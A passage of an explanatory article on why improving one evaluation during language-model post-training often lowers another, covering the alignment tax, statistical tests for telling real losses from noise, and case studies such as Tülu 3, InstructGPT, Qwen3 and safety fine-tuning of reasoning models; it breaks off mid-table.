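# Whack-a-mole effects in language model training: why gains on one evaluation often cost performance on another

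## What is a whack-a-mole effect, and what could cause it?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers train it in several stages and score it along the way with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A change in training that raises one score often lowers another. This is called the whack-a-mole effect, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up each time the player knocks one down. Researchers have studied parts of it under other names. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats "catastrophic forgetting", "alignment tax" and "representation collapse" as labels for one problem, in which a model loses general abilities when developers adapt it to a narrower task.

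Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the pattern on a small scale. Its training data, published with the models (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*), include about 11,000 prompts, called CoCoNot, that train the model to push back when a request rests on a mistake. Roughly 250 of these prompts concern inventions. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer is that he did not invent it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the finished model also rejects true premises in the same format; when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. They trained models on altered data mixtures and confirmed that the training data caused this error. A developer who tested the model only on false premises would have recorded an improvement and missed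 the error.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment at each position in a very large body of text. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the prediction error with respect to each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

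Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want the model to give, and continue the same kind of training on those answers. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts covering general chat, mathematics, coding, safety and other skills. Lambert and colleagues first looked for the best data mixture for each skill, ignoring all other evaluations, to estimate how high each score could go. They then combined the mixtures and kept adding and removing datasets to raise the scores that lagged.

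Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a human or automated judge has marked one answer as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judge's choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage.

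In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Tülu 3 uses verifiable rewards, which means a program checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct, or whether a text has the number of paragraphs the prompt specified, and gives a fixed reward if the answer passes. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The institute kept the sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards for the main versions of its later model family, described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

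### How developers compare checkpoints

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and run the same evaluations on successive checkpoints to see which scores rose and which fell. For the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 76.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The average over six safety tests fell across the same stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Within that average, the score on a test of prompts written to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse dropped from 88.3 to 62.0, while the score on XSTest, which also penalises a model for refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

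Choosing a checkpoint means choosing which losses to accept. Lambert and colleagues evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning and picked the version that did best on a competition mathematics test and a test of precise instruction following. Some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but these models tended to do worse elsewhere. The group also kept a second suite of evaluations unseen until development was over, to check whether its choices had overfitted to the first, but that suite has no safety test.

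More recently, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. In the branch without extended reasoning, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose under DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second test, AILuminate, the same branch's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end. Post-training as a whole therefore made the model much safer, but its later stages reversed some of the gain. Because the stages differ in both data and objective, such a comparison can show where a loss occurred but not what caused it.

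### Capability, alignment and the alignment tax

GSM8K is a capability evaluation, meaning that it tests what a model can do. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by declining to help with a crime or admitting that it does not know something. The two categories overlap. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average four datasets into a safety score and six into a general capability score. One of those six tests whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, which could as easily count as alignment.

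The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended, a worry that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, already discussed under that name. Sun and colleagues write it as a difference,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general evaluations, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the parameters before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for those after it. When the training is for safety, the term safety tax is also common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning makes "inevitably", which puts into the definition something that experiments ought to settle.

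Chen and colleagues use a more careful test. They count a case as degradation only if the score on the target task rose and the general score fell by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Both conditions matter for whack-a-mole effects too, because a training run that improved nothing is just a bad run, and a drop smaller than the tolerance may not be real. But the whack-a-mole effect is broader than the alignment tax. In Tülu 3, the later stages improved mathematics while safety declined, which is the reverse of the alignment tax. Improving one capability can also make another worse, and the same can happen between two alignment goals.

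### The Pareto front

The Pareto front distinguishes avoidable trade-offs from unavoidable ones. It is the set of achievable score combinations in which no score can rise without another falling. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 82 |
| C | 82 | 91 |

Suppose A and B come from the same base model and differ only in the proportion of mathematics to safety examples in their training data. Neither is better on both scores. If nothing better is achievable, both lie on the front, and moving along it from A to B gains ten points of mathematics and loses eight of safety. Checkpoint C beats both of them on both scores. If C required a larger model or a new training method, the front has moved outwards. If C came from the same model with the same resources, A and B were never on the front, and the safety loss that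 seemed necessary for better mathematics was due to a poor training recipe.

In practice, researchers can only draw a front through the checkpoints they have. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) does this with six checkpoints from a supervised fine-tuning run and six from a DPO run. It plots the gain on a target value against the side effects across the model's other values, then joins the checkpoints that no other from the same run beats on both measures. The two methods gave different fronts. Such a front shows the best results of one procedure so far, and the real limit may lie well beyond it.

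Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, approaches the front from theory instead. The derivation assumes that safety and a capability each correspond to a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and that training may shift those states by a distance of at most $B$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ compatible with a capability change $\Delta_C$ is

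$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

At 90 degrees, the model can have the full safety gain $B$ with no change in capability. At 120 degrees, the same gain lowers capability by half of $B$, and at 60 degrees it raises capability by half of $B$. Young defines the tax rate as the squared cosine of the angle, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. The rate therefore measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled, but not whether the coupling hurts or helps.

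### Four possible causes

Limited capacity means that the model has too few parameters, or that developers allow too small an update, to hold all the behaviours they want, so adding one behaviour displaces another. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a model of the same size, with an update of the same size, that held both behaviours at full strength after different training.

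Interference occurs when training a new ability damages an old one, whether or not the model has the capacity for both. Many abilities depend on the same parameters, so an update that reduces the error on safety examples can increase the error on coding. If coding performance were just as poor when developers trained safety and coding together from the start, interference would be a weak explanation, because there would have been no finished ability for a later update to damage.

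One possible cause is overconstrained goals, where no policy (a rule for choosing an answer to each prompt) could meet every target at once, however capable the model. For example, a receptionist told to answer every caller's question and never to reveal where a colleague is must break one of these instructions when a caller asks where Dr Smith has gone. Finding a system of any size that meets every target on the same prompts would show that the goals are not overconstrained.

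Underspecified context can cause a whack-a-mole effect even when the goals are compatible, because the training data or the prompt does not make clear which situation calls for which behaviour. A new waiter, for example, might learn by watching colleagues chat with some tables and keep quiet at others. If nobody mentions that the quiet tables are business lunches, the waiter may go by the colour of the tablecloth instead. Murray and colleagues similarly describe post-training data as showing that a behaviour should occur but rarely defining fully when it should. If the loss persisted after developers had made the desired behaviour clear for every relevant situation, in both the training examples and the prompt, that would be evidence against this explanation.

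Comparing models of different sizes can also help identify the cause. In Young's theory, part of the tax is irreducible because it comes from how the tasks are related in the data. The rest comes from packing many features into a limited number of dimensions, and it shrinks as the model gets wider, provided that the number of capabilities to protect doesn't grow as fast. Young therefore suggests plotting the tax for each task against model width, and interprets a falling curve as a problem that scaling can solve and a plateau as a fundamental trade-off. However, a plateau may not show a fundamental trade-off, because underspecified context could also produce one. A larger model trained on the same ambiguous examples has no better information about when to apply which behaviour.

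The explanations are also compatible with one another. Sun and colleagues base their method on interference between gradients, but they say this is only one source of the alignment tax. They also list data selection, badly specified objectives, refusal calibration, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity.

Limited capacity and interference can even be parts of one mechanism. Chen and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model represents far more features than its internal state has dimensions. The directions $f_i$ that stand for the features must then overlap, and a reading of feature $i$ returns

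$$a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(f_i\cdot f_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's own activity and the sum is contamination from the others. Pretraining text is so varied that any two features are seldom active together, and the overlaps do little harm. Fine-tuning on a narrow domain makes a small group of features active together all the time. In the theory their directions then begin to merge, and on general tasks the contamination grows until the model picks the wrong next word. The shortage of dimensions makes the overlap unavoidable and the narrow update turns it into a loss. If this is right, a wider model and a more careful update could each reduce the damage, and the success of one would not show that the other explanation was wrong.

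## How can a real loss be told from measurement noise?

A score can fall slightly even when the model has not changed, so a loss must be shown to be real before any of these causes can explain it. A score is an average over a limited set of questions, and another equally good set would give a slightly different average. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

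### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that proportion, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.7$ and $n=200$, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If a developer tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 200 questions, both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 4.6 points. A fall from 70% to 65% is only slightly more than one standard error, and two equally good checkpoints would show a fall at least that large about one time in seven.

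By this measure, Tülu 3's drop from 88.3 to 62.0 on trick prompts is far too large to be chance, since it would be more than six standard errors even with only 200 prompts. The rise in unsafe answers from 3.0% to 3.9% in the Olmo 3 branch would be only about one standard error even with 1,000 prompts, so it could be noise.

Testing both checkpoints on the same questions narrows the error. A set that happens to contain many hard questions then lowers both scores, and the bad luck largely cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the difference on a single question as

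$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error. The more the two checkpoints tend to score low on the same questions, the larger the last term and the smaller the standard error.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint answered 140 of 200 questions correctly and the later one 130. If the later one lost 20 correct answers and gained 10, the standard error of the fall is 2.7 points, compared with 4.7 if the two scores are treated as independent. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, uses only the 30 answers that changed. If the checkpoints were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 20 or more of the 30 would be losses 4.9% of the time. With 35 losses and 25 gains, the score would fall by the same 5 points, but the probability would be about 12%. The average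 scores are the same in both cases, so developers need to keep the result for every question.

Sampling answers at random adds noise, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points to pass a two-sided 5% test if the comparison is unpaired and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing the comparison or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after averaging each problem's results over five successive checkpoints.

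The simple formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Finding no significant loss on a small test is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because noise can hide real losses as well as create false ones. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a real fall of 3 points only about one time in four. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a paired comparison needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time.

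### Many evaluations at once

The more evaluations a developer runs, the more likely it is that at least one will show a loss by chance. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, estimates that labs actively try to improve scores on about 50 evaluations, and an OpenAI study of how training for one behaviour affects others used 53. Suppose a developer runs 50 independent evaluations on a model that has not changed, and flags any fall so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The developer will flag an average of $50\times0.05=2.5$ false losses, and the probability of at least one is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

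The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the losses that a developer reports. It starts from the p-value of each fall, which is the probability that an unchanged model would show a fall at least that large. The steps are:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank $k$ the threshold $\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value does not exceed its threshold.
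4. Count the falls at that rank and at all smaller ranks as losses.

Here are five invented results.

| Rank | Evaluation | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | Honesty | 0.022 | 0.02 | no |
| 3 | Translation | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | Safety | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | History | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The largest rank within its threshold is 3, so coding, honesty and translation count as losses. Honesty counts, although it missed its own threshold, because the expected share of false alarms among the three is only about 5%. Five tests of an unchanged model would yield $5\times0.03=0.15$ p-values below 0.03 on average, and here there are three. Safety does not count, although it would have passed an uncorrected test. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.01 for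 every evaluation, and only coding meets it. This correction guards against even a single false alarm but misses more real losses.

Neither correction works if the developer leaves out evaluations that showed no effect or picks the metric after seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends fixing metrics and cutoffs beforehand and reporting every configuration.

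### Picking the best checkpoint

The checkpoint that scores best on a test usually owes part of its score to luck, so choosing it for that score overstates its true accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70% on a safety test with 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 75% on average, but the same checkpoint will score about 70% on new questions.

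Choosing checkpoints by their noisy scores can produce a whack-a-mole pattern even when there is no real trade-off. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good at safety and mathematics, and the developer picks checkpoint A for its safety score and checkpoint B for its mathematics score. A will seem about 5 points safer and B about 5 points better at mathematics. Plotted together, they will look like two points on a Pareto front.

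The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of the random error in their scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation for the top models on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the researchers attributed about 0.9 points of that score to luck. Their estimates across 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

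When a developer trains the highest-scoring checkpoint further and tests the updated model on the questions used to choose that checkpoint, luck in the original score biases the comparison. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies this bias, which equals the amount luck added to the updated model's score minus the amount it added to the parent's. The updated model typically keeps only part of the parent's luck, so the update looks worse than it is. In experiments with two small open models, the bias was 1.07 to 1.75 points. Chen and Li treat it as a safeguard because it makes a useless update harder to approve, but it also creates false losses. The simplest fix is to choose the checkpoint on one half of the questions and compare scores on the other half.

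### How much scores vary between runs

Repeated runs of one model agree closely on tests that are large or heavily averaged. The Olmo 3 team ran 14 models three times each during development, and Lambert reports standard deviations of 0.22 points on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), 0.25 on MATH (a set of mathematics problems), and 1.48 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic models, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than a point over three runs, but the standard deviation was 3.1 points on a test with only 100 questions.

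Competition mathematics is much noisier, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran small reasoning models ten times each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and several reported improvements on that model were within this noise. Averaging over more answers per problem reduces the noise about as much as theory predicts, which is by the square root of the number of answers. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points for a different model with eight answers per problem, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32.

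Agents take many steps and use tools, so small random differences can grow over a run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. Scores also vary for more capable models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs on 50 computer-use tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

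All these figures come from rerunning a finished model. Repeating the training can add far more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the update and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any of the differences between single runs that they had been attributing to better data or better recipes.

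A paired test on the same questions can show that two particular checkpoints differ, but it cannot remove the variation between training runs. Each checkpoint is only one of many that its recipe could have produced. To attribute the difference to the recipe, developers have to train more than once.

### When the score changes but the ability does not

A repeatable drop in score is not always a loss of the ability the test is meant to measure. In the low-scoring Greek run, the model failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Answer format can matter this much because a program usually has to find the answer in the text before it can mark it. According to Lambert, a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Some models can also respond differently when a prompt contains LaTeX, the code for typesetting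 formulas.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a commonsense score 3.0 points lower in all 12 fine-tuned models, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. In mathematics, one of their released models scored 83.3% against 92.9% for its base model, but among answers that ended with the requested line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This second comparison is only suggestive, because a model may be more likely to drop the format on problems it finds hard. Failing to follow the format still matters to a developer whose software depends on it, even if the model's skill at mathematics hasn't declined.

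Response length can have a similar effect. Evaluations cap the number of word fragments a model may write, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower caps reduced scores because they cut off answers. If training makes a model reason at greater length, the old cap may lower its score by cutting off answers that would have been correct. The same cap also allows fewer words in some languages. The Greek text needed 2.3 to 2.5 times as many fragments per word as English.

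Refusals are easy to mistake for ignorance. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 chemistry questions correctly. After safety training, it declines 12 of the 200 and answers 132 of the other 188 correctly. Its score has fallen from 70% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted is still 70%. The developer should report both numbers, and ask the refused questions again with a clearly harmless purpose, in case they were also the hardest.

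An apparent loss can also come from the grader. *MARO* (2026) summarises research showing that when another language model grades the answers, its verdict can depend on their order or length, favour its own style, and change when the developer repeats the same request. Software bugs can also distort scores. In the Greek project, a faulty program left a stray marker in front of correct answers from one model, so the grader marked them wrong. After the bug was fixed, the apparent loss of grammatical ability became a gain.

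### Training on the test task

Models can also differ in how much they were trained on the kind of task a test uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from training on leaked test questions. A developer might include multiple-choice exercises in the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results, without training the model on the test itself.

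They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Larger training runs give better scores, so they fitted

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which scores start to rise above random guessing, and $r$ the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

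The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. To test the explanation directly, they fine-tuned copies of only the older models on the same kind of data. The copies gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads, and this advantage also vanished once the originals and copies all received the same further training.

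The question format alone could produce the gap. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the options were removed. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more.

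When one model seems to do worse than another on a benchmark, the gap may reflect how much each has practised that style of question. The same applies to successive checkpoints if one stage of training contains many benchmark-style exercises and the next contains none. Giving both checkpoints the same practice is a useful check, but 600,000 mathematics examples could also reteach an ability that had really been lost. Changing the form of the questions is a safer first step because it involves no further training.

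### The minimum evidence for a trade-off

Before calling a fall a trade-off, a developer needs reason to think that the same training caused both the gain and the loss, and should at least have established the following:

1. Both checkpoints answered the same questions under the same settings, and the fall is large compared with its paired standard error.
2. Those questions played no part in choosing either checkpoint.
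3. The fall survives a correction for all the evaluations that the developer ran, and the gain on the target test is just as secure.
4. The fall remains after separating wrong answers from refused, cut-off or unreadable ones, and after trying another question format.
5. The gain and the fall both recur when the developer repeats the training with new seeds, and neither appears in control runs of equal length without the target data.

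The last condition requires at least three runs with the target data and three without. If the target data made no difference, all three target runs would score below all three controls one time in 20, which just reaches the 5% level.

One comparison in the Greek project came close to this standard. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models on reasoning examples alone and nine with a second phase that added ordinary conversations. The models without the second phase averaged 73.6, against 66.7 for those with it, and scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. Randomly shuffling the labels would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. But the versions of the training data were not balanced between the groups, and comparing only models with matching versions gave an inconclusive result. The models with the second phase also failed to write the requested answer line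 on 33 to 40% of questions, against 2 to 12% for the others, so part of this well-replicated fall came from a change in how the models presented their answers.

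## How often does training for one evaluation lower another?

One of the earliest well-documented cases is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model that only continued text, to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on example answers and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the reinforcement learning greatly lowered scores on standard language benchmarks. The table gives scores for models with 175 billion parameters, tested with a few worked examples in the prompt.

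| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
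| WSC (pronouns) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| SST (sentiment) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Six of the eight scores were lower after reinforcement learning than they had been in GPT-3. The last column shows what happened when the researchers kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text at the same time. They maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right],$$

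where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on predicting pretraining text. With $\gamma$ at zero, the result is the fourth column of the table.

Mixing in pretraining text left four scores below GPT-3's, but the WSC drop is only one question out of 104, and the SST drop is about five out of 872. Only DROP and translation remained clearly worse, and the judges liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the drift penalty worked much less well. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default, which cut the reward sharply and still did not restore the DROP and SQuADv2 scores. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only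 to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts rarely use.

The remedy doubled the training time. It also lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 75% to 69% in one prompt format and from 59% to 32% in another, though the share rose in a third. The recovery also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after fine-tuning and to 13.1 after reinforcement learning, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences may lose points for correct answers unless the examples show it the expected form.

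### A loss that a developer chose to accept

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives more recent scores for a model with 32 billion parameters at three points in its post-training. The first is after reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, when the model reasoned at length before every answer. The second is after fine-tuning to also give quick answers on request, and the third is after reinforcement learning on a wide range of general tasks. The scores below are for answers with extended reasoning.

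| Evaluation | After reasoning training | After adding quick answers | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
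| ToolUse (internal test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The full table gives scores at all three stages for twelve evaluations. Between the first stage and the last, eight scores rose, by as much as 22 points, and four fell, by at most 2.7. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and says it chose "to accept this performance trade-off" to make the model more versatile.

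The losses are so small that they may not be real. The AIME fall of 2.4 points is less than one problem out of 30, and the table has no error bars. The model's AIME score for quick answers rose from 28.5 to 31.0 in the last stage, so general training did not make it worse at mathematics across the board. The LiveCodeBench loss is more likely to be real, because that score fell in both stages. The table has no safety test, so it can't show whether safety declined during training, as it did in Tülu 3.

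### Adding safety to a finished reasoning model

The developers of InstructGPT and Qwen3 controlled the whole training process and could adjust it when a score fell. Much larger losses appear when researchers add a narrow stage of training to a finished model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added such a stage to three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters. According to the paper, all three started from the same Qwen model, which other groups had then trained on different sets of worked reasoning.

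The researchers compared two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, contains long reasoning that works through the harmful request. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples of one kind or the other for five passes through the data. On eight GPUs, this took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

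To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 1,000 unseen harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and had another model judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, their main model.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
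| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three reasoning tests than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points, compared with 31 for DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal losses are far larger than sampling error. The SafeChain losses are less certain individually, because the AIME drop is three problems and the GPQA drop is about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent. However, scores fell on all three tests.

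Results for the other two models vary more than the paper's title suggests. On a DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered GPQA by only 1 point, which is two questions, but it also reduced harmful answers by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the GPQA loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. On the third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered GPQA by 8 points while the share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because safety did not improve, that run would not count as a trade-off under the test for degradation that Chen and colleagues proposed. On all three models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA by 15 to 23 points and brought harmful answers below 7%.

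Reasoning training had reduced safety by just as much. It had raised the three models' GPQA scores by 18, 15 and 9 points, and their share of harmful answers by 44, 34 and 13 points, though it was not meant to affect how they handled harmful requests. The model that gained most in reasoning also lost most in safety, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

The researchers conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when training runs in this order. Their comparison gives some reason for doubt, because the accuracy lost for a given gain in safety depended heavily on the data. For each point of reduction in harmfulness, s1.1-32B lost about half a point of average accuracy with DirectRefusal and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain. The last few harmful answers may be the hardest to remove without losing accuracy, which would account for part of the gap. But the safety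 data contained no mathematics or science, so the models weren't trained to keep reasoning at length on harmless problems. It is also impossible to tell from the study's two measures whether a model had become worse at science or had started refusing some of the questions.

### Losses outside the usual benchmarks

These studies mostly test models on questions with a right answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a much wider range of behaviour after adapting models to legal or medical work, a common setting in business. It used seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Some copies received supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field. Others received DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, 40% of them from the field, and a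 third set received fine-tuning followed by DPO.

CapTrack has 52 measures, built on 28 existing benchmarks and sorted into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages. WILL covers what it does by default, including how often it refuses and how long its answers are. HOW covers how reliably it carries out a request, for example whether it keeps to a required format, uses tools correctly and follows instructions from earlier in a conversation. Each result is a percentage change from the model before adaptation, so falls from 50 to 45 and from 10 to 9 both count as a 10% drop.

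Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, much of it to abilities other than factual knowledge. This table shows some average changes after fine-tuning on the legal data.

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
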